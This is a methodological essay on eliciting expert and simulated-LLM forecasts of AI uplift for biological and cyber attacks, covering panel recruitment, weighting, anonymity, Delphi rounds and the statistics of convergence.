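Of the experts, 27 (59%) said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 (24%) only biosecurity, and eight (17%) only laboratory biology. Most (78%) had a doctorate. The most common fields of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%).

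This is a good mix of experts for judging whether a beginner could make a virus. But the experts described their own expertise, and "laboratory biology" could mean anything from a few years of graduate work to running a virology group. The published breakdown also has no category for people who study terrorists or work on AI.

The panel's clearest known error was expecting AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The superforecasters also expected the capabilities in the survey to take until about 2030, so including these generalists did not make up for the panel's limited knowledge of AI. Adding a few AI researchers might have improved the estimated dates, but probably not the judgments about what the capabilities would mean in a laboratory.

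The recruitment channels probably also reached people with different attitudes. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity have chosen to spend time on the danger, while most heads of molecular biology laboratories use the relevant techniques for unrelated research. If the two groups' estimates differ, the panel's median depends partly on how many people from each channel accepted. Publishing a median for each channel would show, at least roughly, whether this matters.

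The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar risk estimates under the various AI capabilities, so the choice between experts and generalists made little difference on the main question. The large gap between superforecasters and virologists in the survey about the trial therefore won't necessarily appear on other questions.

### Who predicted the laboratory trial best

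The survey by Parry and colleagues is the clearest available test of which kind of respondent is more accurate, because all the groups forecast the same result and the researchers could check it within months.

| | Respondents | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 30 | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Biosecurity experts (median) | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | – |
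| Virologists (median) | 17 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Whole panel (median) | 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Active Site's planning assumption | – | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result of the trial | – | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to both results and virologists were furthest away, but all three groups expected too much of the novices in the trial. The virologists may have been thinking of the students they teach, who have supervisors and tested protocols. The novices had no human guidance and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

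The differences between the groups are not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. When Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for novices with language models and 0.179 for those without. When they compared superforecasters with all the experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. These p-values come from t-tests, which compare means, so a few superforecasters with very high forecasts could have hidden a difference that is visible in the medians.

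The researchers also used bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling the existing respondents and recalculating the medians. The three groups came out in the same order in more than 75% of these samples. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, which seems too strong because it could have differed in up to a quarter of the samples. Bootstrapping the respondents also doesn't account for chance in the trial itself.

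Hong and colleagues report that only four of 77 novices with language models and five of 76 without them completed the core tasks. With so few successes, luck could have changed the success rates a lot. A standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1% to 13% with language models and from about 2% to 15% without. The virologists' forecasts of 40% and 30% are far outside these ranges. But the trial can't show that the superforecasters' forecast of 8% for the internet-only group was better than the whole panel's 12%, because both are within that group's range.

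The ranking is even less certain for uplift, the main subject of these surveys. Superforecasters came closest on the success rates themselves, but their medians imply that language models double the success rate, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third. The trial's 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and includes every ratio in the table. In a later analysis that pooled evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply. This may be a coincidence, and a forecaster who starts at 30% has less room to multiply that figure than one who starts at 8%. Still, the claim that superforecasters were more accurate holds only for the success rates, not for the effect of AI.

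Another problem is that there was only one trial, and its results were lower than almost anyone had expected. Forecasters who tend to give low numbers will do well on such a test. Superforecasters seem to have this tendency, at least for catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median probability of human extinction was a sixth of the experts'. If a third of the novices had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters. A fair test would need several trials, some with surprisingly high results.

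### Refusals and drop-outs

Many of the people researchers approach never give an estimate. For their ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies. Nine (21%) accepted. The researchers call them a convenience sample, meaning the people available rather than a random selection.

For the earlier malware pilot, Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted. Two then couldn't attend for personal reasons and two left after the first hour, so seven answered all the questions. After the researchers excluded two for misreading the question, the main results came from five people, a quarter of those invited. The pilot took two hours and paid $200 to those who could accept money, while the ransomware study took weeks. The shorter commitment may explain why a larger share accepted the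 pilot invitation, although the researchers also approached different people.

With so many refusals, the panel's median puts no limit on what the median of everyone approached would have been. If all 43 people approached had answered, the median would have been the 22nd answer in order of size. The 34 who did not take part might all have given higher estimates than the panel, or all lower ones, which would have put the 22nd answer above or below every estimate the panel gave. The panel's answers can limit the median from both sides only if more than half of those approached respond.

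Drop-out between two rounds is usually a smaller problem. Of the 77 people in the first survey by Parry and colleagues, 65 returned for the second. Whatever the missing 12 would have answered, the median for all 77 must lie between the 27th and 39th of the 65 answers, ranked from lowest to highest. But this range does not account for the people who refused the first invitation.

Refusals bias the result only if they are related to people's opinions. Suppose 20 of the 43 experts approached expect AI to help attackers a lot and 23 expect it to help only a little. If seven of the first group and two of the second accept, seven of the nine panelists will expect a lot of help, although most of the experts approached expect little. If people refuse only because they are busy, the panel will be small but not systematically different from the group approached.

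### Interest, referrals and sponsors

Interest in the subject could push estimates up, because people who worry about AI-enabled attacks are more likely to open the invitation, attend the workshops where researchers recruit and spend several unpaid hours on the questions. The XPT's organisers recruited some of its experts through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who work on global catastrophic risks, and through organisations that study such risks. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%.

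The organisers expected their biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophes than, for example, attendees of a global health security conference. This complicates comparisons between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups differ in their social circles and prior interests as well as in knowledge. But a prior interest in the risk isn't necessarily a bias. Some people may have started working on the risk because they knew enough biology to find it alarming, and excluding them would make the panel less informed.

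Selection could also push estimates down. Synthetic biologists might play down a risk that could lead to stricter regulation of their work. Security professionals who think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do may welcome the chance to say so. The people with the most alarming information may be bound by secrecy. No published study of AI uplift shows which of these effects is strongest, so a volunteer panel's estimate is not necessarily too high.

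Asking respondents to suggest other participants adds another problem, because they mostly name friends and colleagues, who often share their views. A chain of referrals that starts with a few worried people, or a few sceptics, will tend to recruit more of the same. The median then moves towards the views of the first few contacts, and the spread becomes narrower than it is in the field as a whole.

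Few people know both AI and cybersecurity, so it is understandable that some specialists both take part in these studies and co-author them. Nine participants in the malware pilot let SaferAI publish their names. One of them was a co-author of the pilot, and three others later became co-authors of the ransomware study. This overlap makes agreement between two SaferAI studies weaker evidence than agreement between studies by separate groups. Readers can see the overlap only because SaferAI published the names. The XPT's organisers kept participants' institutions confidential, which may have made recruitment easier but rules out this kind of check.

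A larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, 52% of whom rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws as a critical risk. The foreword presents the sample size as protection against bias in either direction. But if worried people are twice as likely to respond, they will be as over-represented among 1,000 respondents as among 100. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Invitations that mention such a sponsor may attract people who agree with it and put off those who don't.

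Researchers can check for some of these problems:

- They can publish the numbers invited, accepted and finished for each recruitment channel, along with each channel's median.
- They can ask people who decline to answer a single question, such as whether AI has more than doubled the risk. Even ten replies would help to show whether refusals are related to opinions.
- They can compare people who accepted at once with those who needed several reminders. If the second group gives lower estimates, those who never replied might give lower estimates still.
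- They can record who referred whom and recalculate the median with only one person from each chain.

These checks can reveal a bias but can't prove that a panel is representative. Proving it would require comparing the panel with a list of all biosecurity experts, which nobody has. The XPT's organisers said they weren't sure what such a list would look like.

### Equal weights or weights from test questions

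Once researchers have a panel, they have to decide whether to weight every answer equally. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts the same weight. The alternative is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

Roger Cooke described the best-known method, the classical model, in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities in their field that they don't know but the researchers do, or soon will. The researchers then score each expert on calibration, which is how well the percentiles match reality, and on how narrow the ranges are. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high, and 5% above the high. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and researchers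 can give experts with poor calibration no weight.

With ten test questions, an expert whose 90% ranges are accurate should expect about one true value to fall outside them. The chance of five or more falling outside is about 1 in 600. An expert who misses five will therefore have almost no influence on the result, however distinguished they are.

This method has fairly good evidence from other fields. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies, calculating the weights from 80% of each study's test questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that combines calibration with narrowness. They scored better because their ranges were narrower, while their calibration on the remaining questions was somewhat worse. That may be a bad tradeoff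 for a government that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence about a catastrophe.

Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the result much. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published a survey of 22 specialists on how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reanalysed the survey's data and found that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equal-weighted one.

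Parry and colleagues did something similar for biological risk. They scored their respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes and analysed the 15 best scorers separately. Ten of these were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts; none were virologists. In the first survey, this group's median for the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. Even among these top scorers, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range. The researchers tried several cut-offs and acknowledge that choosing the top 20% was arbitrary.

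This comparison is weaker than 12 questions would suggest because the forecasts were all about a single trial. Someone who underestimated the novices on one task would probably underestimate them on the others, so the questions measure much the same thing. Skill at predicting laboratory results also may not carry over to predicting epidemics, which depend on attackers and public health measures as well.

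Finding suitable test questions is probably the biggest obstacle to performance weighting in surveys of AI uplift. Questions about the laboratory trial favour people who expected AI to be of little practical help, while questions about when AI would match virologists on the troubleshooting test would have favoured people who expected rapid progress. Both groups were right about something but may well have opposite views on the risk, so researchers who choose only one kind of question could unintentionally push the result up or down.

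Weighting also makes a small panel smaller. If w is each expert's share of the total weight, a common measure of the effective number of experts is:

effective number = 1 / (sum of w²)

If one of nine experts gets half of the total weight and the other eight share the rest equally, the effective number of experts is about 3.6. For present surveys, it seems best to use equal weights for the main result and to publish next to it a performance-weighted result based on test questions about both laboratory work and AI progress.

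### Simulated experts

Because human experts are scarce, some researchers also use simulated experts, language models prompted to answer as a domain expert would. SaferAI's human panel covered only one of its nine cyber risk models. To produce estimates for all nine, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas, each describing a cybersecurity expert with different skills. They gave Claude the baseline and instructed it to break each benchmark task into steps before estimating the effect of AI. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

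The researchers could compare the simulated and human panels for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human ones by no more than 6% on average and 15% at most. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. A risk model multiplies such quantities together, so the errors compound. In the extreme case where the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack are all 70% too low, the calculated damage is 2.7% of what it should be. Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the simulated experts' total risk estimates may be systematically too low.

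The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because both panels saw the same baselines and a probability that starts at 60% can't rise very far. A useful comparison would be with answers that simply repeat the baseline every time. If those also came within, say, 10% of the human answers, the simulated experts would have shown little judgement of their own.

The simulated experts also varied less than the human ones. Like some of the human experts in the malware pilot, they sometimes mistakenly gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one.

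Lorenz and Fritz tested their method, Scalable Delphi, more broadly. It uses language models for the whole panel and for the mediator that summarises the answers between rounds. They first tested it on questions with known answers, asking the simulated panels to predict an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other agents. On three benchmarks, the predictions of panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a baseline that predicted the average of the other results. Correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

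When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions became much worse, so the panels were using what they knew about particular AI systems. This is a real skill, but predicting an AI system's test score is very different from predicting what a criminal will do with the system. The ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

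Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human surveys with simulated panels. The malware pilot appeared after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, so neither model could have memorised its results. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 can't have been close to both. Agreement with human experts therefore depends on which group researchers choose for the comparison.

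In the ransomware study, the simulated panels again followed the human medians well on probabilities but not on quantities. Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a larger effect than the human experts at high levels of AI capability, whereas the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts had been too low. The direction of the error depends on the model and the prompt, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. For the ice sheets, the two simulated panels' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, compared with 120 for the human experts. By 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

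Giving a model different personas is a poor substitute for recruiting a varied panel. In the repeat of the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. In the malware study, replacing the five cybersecurity specialists with five identical superforecaster personas changed the estimates by only two or three points. Human superforecasters and virologists differed by 24 points on the trial, so personas are unlikely to show how the choice of human panel would affect the result.

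This is why agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence. The copies have the same training data and are likely to make the same mistakes. If n estimates have errors of similar size and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.9, five copies are equivalent to 1.09 independent estimates and a thousand copies to 1.11. Human experts share mistakes too, as the forecasts of the laboratory trial show, but they have read different things and worked in different places. If ρ were 0.3 for the nine human experts in the ransomware study, they would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent estimates. Lorenz and Fritz recommend disagreement between different models, or between personas in the first round, as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread.

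Simulated panels may be more useful for testing a questionnaire than for answering it. In the ransomware study, one question was about the ransom paid after a successful attack. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In both simulated panels, four of the five personas multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz found this misreading in the models' written reasoning and reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Researchers could run a trial like this before the survey to correct the wording without asking experts to answer again.

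## Anonymity, discussion and second rounds

Researchers have to decide whether panel members can see one another's answers, discuss them and change their own. Feedback can correct a misunderstanding or spread a fact that only one person knew. It can also make people agree merely because others do, and the final figures may look the same in both cases.

### Anonymous to whom

A respondent can be anonymous to the other panellists, to the researchers or to the public, and researchers can offer any one of these kinds of anonymity without the others.

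Anonymity among panellists protects against deference. A young virologist may not want to contradict the head of a famous laboratory, and the head may not want junior colleagues to watch them change their mind. But anonymity also prevents panellists from considering who made a claim when they judge it. "Beginners usually fail at this step" deserves more weight from someone who has trained fifty beginners than from someone who has only read about it. Researchers can attach a short description to each comment, such as "virologist, ten years in the laboratory", though in a small field that may be enough to identify the person.

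Anonymity from the researchers protects participants who want to please the organisers or don't trust them to keep a secret. But the researchers then can't check credentials or ask what an odd answer meant. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues confirmed two misreadings by talking to the participants after the workshop, which required knowing who they were. Researchers also need to match each person's answers between rounds. A third party could check credentials and hand out codes for matching answers, but few surveys of this size can afford one.

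Public anonymity protects respondents' reputations and shields them from their employers. An employee of an AI company who estimates that its models double the risk of an attack may be contradicting the company's own safety claims, and a government official may need permission to give any estimate at all. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds and argue that collecting answers anonymously limited the influence of individual interests. Anonymity does remove the temptation to answer for an audience, but it also reduces accountability. Unless the published data include each panellist's type of employer, it is harder to check whether the nine from frontier AI companies rated the risks lower than everyone else.

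Some studies name their panellists but don't say who gave which answer. SaferAI did this in the malware pilot, and many panellists in the 2026 study are co-authors of the report. Naming panellists lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but when the panel is small, leaving names off the answers protects panellists less than it seems to. Nine people agreed to let SaferAI name them, so each numbered row in the appendix has only a few possible authors. The written reasons narrow the possibilities further. For example, one expert admits to being bad at Java, which a close colleague might recognise.

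### Experiments with anonymous and open groups

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) had people compare the lengths of lines after learning that the rest of the group had chosen a wrong answer. Participants who answered anonymously, by pressing a button in a separate cubicle, went along with the group less often than those who answered face to face. Anonymity can reduce the fear of standing out. But the anonymous participants still made some of the same mistakes, presumably because they took the others' answers as evidence, which anonymity can't prevent.

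In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed the method, compared it with face-to-face discussion. Students answered factual questions whose answers could be checked in an almanac. Discussion made the group's estimates worse more often than better, while anonymous feedback more often improved them.

A later experiment found a smaller difference. Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, asked 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi groups did as well as face-to-face meetings on eight questions and better on two.

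The last two experiments don't isolate the effect of anonymity, because a Delphi group also differs from a meeting in how its members exchange information and how long they spend on each question. None of the three concerns AI uplift. The participants didn't risk upsetting an employer or damaging a professional reputation, so anonymity may matter more to a biosecurity expert than it did to these volunteers. On this evidence, hiding names when people give their first answers is a sensible precaution, but it probably won't improve accuracy much.

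### When the reasons are dangerous

An expert's reasons for an estimate can be unsafe to share even when the estimate itself is harmless. To convince colleagues that an attack is easier than they believe, an expert may have to describe how to carry it out.

The organisers of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, therefore kept the most severe questions about pathogens out of its discussions. These covered human extinction and catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, participants answered them in separate surveys before and after the tournament, giving numbers without reasons. Participants did discuss less extreme questions, such as whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of the population. The arguments their teams recorded were general, such as those about historical frequencies and whether a state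 has much use for a weapon it can't aim.

This precaution left the largest disagreement about biology unexplained. After the tournament, the median biorisk expert put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. Without written reasons, nobody can tell whether the two groups disagreed about the technology, the attackers or what it would take to kill everyone.

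Some answers changed between the two surveys even though participants had not discussed the questions. The superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Participants may have applied arguments they had heard on the questions they were allowed to discuss. But only seven of the 14 biorisk experts took the second survey, so the small rise in their median is very weak evidence that they changed their minds. Even if none of them did, the median of the remaining seven could be anything from the 4th to the 11th of the original 14 answers, depending on who dropped out.

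Feedback without reasons may also be less useful. In *The Impact of Task Characteristics on the Performance of Structured Group Forecasting Techniques*, Gene Rowe and George Wright (1996) found that people who received others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only numbers, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. A survey that circulates only numbers may therefore produce more agreement, with less justification, than one that circulates arguments.

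Researchers can allow limited discussion by reading comments before passing them on and removing technical details. They can also ask respondents to choose the main reason for their answer from a fixed list, with options such as "few people want to do this" or "safeguards will hold". Much of the disagreement about AI uplift concerns attackers' motives, their persistence and the strength of defences, which people can discuss in general terms. For the remaining questions, researchers could limit the discussion to people they have vetted, but those respondents would not be anonymous to the researchers.

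### A Delphi round and an IDEA round

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study online between September and November 2025. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. They answered alone and could add reasons. The researchers then drew histograms of the answers and removed names from the comments. In October the experts saw both and could revise their ratings. In November they saw the October results and could revise again.

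Feedback in such a study passes through the researchers, who can unintentionally influence the second round. Saeri and colleagues showed experts both the comments and AI-generated summaries of them. Their published example, about AI systems that pursue their own goals, begins with the experts who are concerned and ends with those who find the risk implausible. A hurried reader might assume the first group is the majority. Randomizing the order of the two sides would be an easy fix.

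The researchers also filled in each person's previous answers on the later questionnaires to save time, since the survey covered 24 risks. This made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer might come from an expert who had weighed the new arguments and rejected them or from one who had clicked past the page.

In an IDEA round, panellists talk to each other directly. In the malware pilot, experts read about a benchmark task and entered their first estimates in a shared spreadsheet, usually with a short reason. They then discussed the estimates with a moderator and revised them. The researchers averaged the final estimates.

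For example, Expert 3 first gave an estimate of 40% for the 244-minute task, on the grounds that an AI able to solve it could reason about several layers of security. The other two group members had written 55% and 60%, and one of them remarked that the task was more realistic than earlier ones. After the discussion, Expert 3 raised the estimate to 55%. The appendix gives no reason for the change, so the expert may have heard a good argument or may not have wanted to be the lowest.

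Discussion in an IDEA round largely removes anonymity among panellists, especially in a group of three or four. A shared spreadsheet can also compromise the first estimates if panellists can see others' answers before entering their own. A form that hides all answers until everyone has submitted would prevent this.

### Two groups in the malware pilot

Murray and colleagues divided the malware panel into two groups because groups larger than five tend not to use every member's opinion. They put participants from the same organisation into different groups and gave each group members from the public and private sectors. Both groups saw the same material but ended up with very different answers.

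The table gives each expert's first and final estimates of the percentage chance that a criminal group would successfully create malware. The columns show how long the fastest human team took on the hardest task the AI can solve. The last row is group A's average minus group B's, in percentage points.

| Expert | Group | 7 minutes | 42 minutes | 123 minutes | 244 minutes | 330 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
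| 1 | A | 30 → 28 | 55 → 45 | 40 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 65 → 70 |
| 2 | A | 28 → 29 | 40 → 41 | – | – | – |
| 3 | A | 35 → 28 | 35 → 35 | 30 → 32 | 40 → 55 | 70 → 70 |
| 4 | A | 27 → 28 | 42 → 45 | 50 → 45 | 60 → 60 | 75 → 75 |
| 5 | B | 25 → 25.5 | 27 → 27 | 30 → 30 | 35 → 33 | 37 → 38 |
| 6 | B | 75 → 30 | 25.1 → 28 | – | – | – |
| 7 | B | 25.5 → 25.5 | 30 → 28 | 30 → 30 | 32 → 33 | 38 → 38 |
| Gap | | −11.8 → 1.3 | 15.6 → 13.8 | 10 → 9 | 18.2 → 25.3 | 32.5 → 33.7 |

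Experts 2 and 6 answered only the first two tasks, so they are probably the two people who had to leave after an hour. If so, the appendix omits the answers that the researchers excluded because of misreadings.

On the easiest task, the range of estimates fell from 50 percentage points to 4.5, mostly because Expert 6 moved from 75% to 30%. Without this expert, the range would have fallen from 10 points to 3.5. The appendix gives no reason for the original 75%. If it came from a misunderstanding, the discussion corrected it, as discussion in the IDEA protocol is meant to do.

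The second task shows more clearly how discussion affected ordinary differences of opinion. Within group A, the range fell from 20 points to 10, mainly because Expert 1 came down from 55% to 45%. The gap between the two groups' averages fell only from about 16 points to 14. Nobody in group A had heard group B's arguments, so there was no reason for that gap to close.

The groups later moved further apart. On the 244-minute task, the range of estimates fell from 20 points to 5 in group A and from 3 to 0 in group B, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. The difference between the groups accounted for 64% of the variance in the first estimates and 98% in the final ones, so the five experts' final answers contained little more information than two opinions would have.

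Each group had settled on its own view of what the benchmark measures. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. It also thought the harder tasks were close to real malware development. Group B considered the puzzles too isolated to resemble real attacks, and added that few criminals know how to use a language model effectively. Both arguments are reasonable, and they are compatible because a criminal group can lack technical skills and also be bad at using AI.

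One comment suggests that discussing earlier tasks influenced experts' first estimates on later ones. Before group B discussed the hardest task, its Expert 5 wrote that earlier discussion had been a reason to focus less on how hard a task is and more on how closely it resembles a real network. So the "first" estimates were independent only for the first task. On that task, the two groups' averages were less than five points apart, excluding Expert 6.

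Discussion may not have created the split. Experts may have had nothing to disagree about on the easiest task, and the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random. With three or four people in each group, the more optimistic ones could easily have ended up together by chance. Written estimates for all five tasks before any discussion would have shown how much of the final gap was there from the start.

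The split matters because either group could have been the whole panel. For the hardest task, group A's final average was 72%, or 2.9 times the 25% baseline, while group B's was 38%, or 1.5 times the baseline. A study with only one of these groups would have shown good agreement among its experts, with no sign of the other view.

Merging groups A and B for a last discussion would have shown whether they still disagreed after hearing each other's arguments. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a similar process in the XPT. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type and revised them. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of domain experts to discuss and revise their forecasts again. The organisers concluded that the tournament had changed few minds, although they paid people for persuading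 others. Merging groups A and B might not have produced agreement either, but it would have given readers better reason to believe that the disagreement was real.

### The resurvey after the laboratory trial

After the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues asked 65 members of their panel for a second estimate of the risk of an outbreak. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers moved closer together. By then, respondents had learned both the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Parry and colleagues suggest that both contributed to the greater agreement, but they can't tell how much each contributed.

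Of the 35 people who changed their estimates, 26 lowered them, which is some evidence that the trial mattered. If people had only moved towards the median, about as many should have raised their estimates as lowered them, because roughly half of the panel started on each side. With both directions equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 170 surveys.

Conformity could still produce such a split. Someone who answered 3% and sees a median of 0.3% may feel that their answer was far too high. An answer of 0.005% is about 60 times lower than the median but only 0.295 percentage points away, so it may not seem worth correcting. Three months of news about AI could also have changed people's estimates.

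Estimates fell much more on the question of whether novices could complete a full protocol for producing a virus, which was closer to the trial. One would expect this if respondents were reacting to the evidence, since the trial is more informative about laboratory skills than about outbreaks.

Another comparison, however, suggests that something besides surprise led some respondents to lower their estimates of outbreak risk. The 15 people with the most accurate forecasts had less reason to be surprised by the trial's results, so they should have been less likely to lower their estimates. But the share who did was 40% both in this group (6 of 15) and among the other respondents (20 of 50). This evidence is weak because the group of 15 is small and many of its members had probably overestimated the novices too.

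Drop-out complicates the comparison further. If the 12 people who didn't return had given the six highest and six lowest estimates, the middle half of the remaining answers would run from about the 29th to the 71st percentile of the original ones, instead of from the 25th to the 75th. The range would have narrowed slightly without anyone changing their mind. Drop-out also affects the median. According to a footnote by Parry and colleagues, the starting figure is 0.3% or 0.2% depending on whether the calculation includes the people who left, a difference as large as the entire reported fall.

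The counts of people who raised or lowered their estimates don't have this problem, because they compare each person's two answers. Researchers could likewise calculate the interquartile ranges for both rounds using the same 65 people. They could also have separated the effect of the trial from that of the other forecasts by showing respondents the trial results, asking for an estimate, then showing the forecasts and asking again. This would have required only one more answer from each person.

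The panel agreed even more closely about the next trial. Asked to predict the success rate of novices with language models if someone repeated the trial in 2026, the median respondent said 7%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. With 77 novices, as in the original group, only five successes would give a rate in that range, and the chance of getting exactly five is less than one in five even if the true success rate is 7%. The respondents' best guesses varied far less than the results of identical trials would by chance, probably because most respondents had started from the published result of 5.2% and added a little for better models.

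### The Delphi studies of 2015 and 2026

Repeated rounds don't always bring experts into agreement. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a two-round Delphi study of 59 US experts in fields such as biodefence, public health and counterterrorism. Boddie later presented the study to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention in *Assessing the Biological Threat* (2015). The researchers kept answers anonymous to get a collective opinion without "groupthink", the pressure to agree that can build up in a group. They found large disagreement about the threat.

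The experts agreed more about comparisons. They rated states as significantly less likely to use biological weapons than terrorists or other non-state groups (p < 0.001). Among non-state groups, they considered religious extremists the most likely users, but not by a significant margin. Even this much agreement helps in deciding where to direct defences.

Experts can also agree with a statement without agreeing on what it means. Of the 59 experts, 51 thought that there was a "red line" that biological research should not cross, but few of them defined it. If researchers had told the panel that 86% believed in a red line, the next round might well have brought the figure closer to 100% without establishing what the line was.

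The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues had a much larger panel but asked less specific questions. One of its 24 risks combined cyberattacks with the development or use of weapons, including biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous ones. The experts gave this category an average 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and 12% if practical, cost-effective measures were taken against AI risks. 26.8% of the panel named it among the three risks that worried them most, a larger share than for any other risk.

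The experts did not give a baseline without AI, so these figures are not estimates of uplift. They are compatible with the much lower estimates from the biology surveys, because the surveys cover different events. A 21% risk over five years is about 4.6% a year, 15 times the 0.3% from Parry and colleagues, but it Includes cyberattacks that cause $100 billion in losses, which are irrelevant to the biology estimate. The 21% is also an average, so a few very high answers may have raised it.

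It is hard to tell what the second and third rounds added in either study. Boddie's presentation does not compare the first round with the second. Saeri and colleagues report final distributions and describe their procedure in detail, but neither their main text nor their supplement lists how much the answers changed between rounds. They have published their data, so other researchers can look into this.

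Each extra round also loses participants. In the 2026 study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a Delphi study of specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, cites high drop-out as one reason for asking participants to refer others.

Saeri and colleagues found more agreement on extreme ratings of vulnerability than on moderate ones. On their five-point scale, 81% of the items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") reached consensus, compared with 14% of the items with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Part of this gap comes from how they defined consensus. In their supplement, at least 90% of the answers must lie within one point of the median and more than half must match it exactly, while in their main text the second threshold is more than 60%. Items with a median of 5 automatically meet the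 supplement's second requirement, because 5 is the highest rating and can only be the median if more than half of the experts chose it. A median of 3 can occur even when few experts chose 3. The experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

The study set no consensus threshold for the severity of harm, where experts differed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. The paper says the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. This seems the right approach for surveys of uplift too, because requiring a level of agreement would put pressure on people with unusual views, some of whom may know something the others don't.

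### Does agreement make a panel more accurate?

When experts move towards each other, their individual answers become more accurate on average even if the group learns nothing. With squared errors, the relation is:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their answers

Convergence among experts improves a panel's average forecast only if it moves that average closer to the true figure. Suppose two experts forecast that 20% and 40% of novices will succeed, and the true figure is 10%. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, an average of 500. The average of their forecasts, 30%, has a squared error of 400, and the remaining 100 is the variance of their answers. If they talk and both settle on 30%, the variance falls to zero and the average individual squared error falls to 400, but the panel's average is still 20 points too high.

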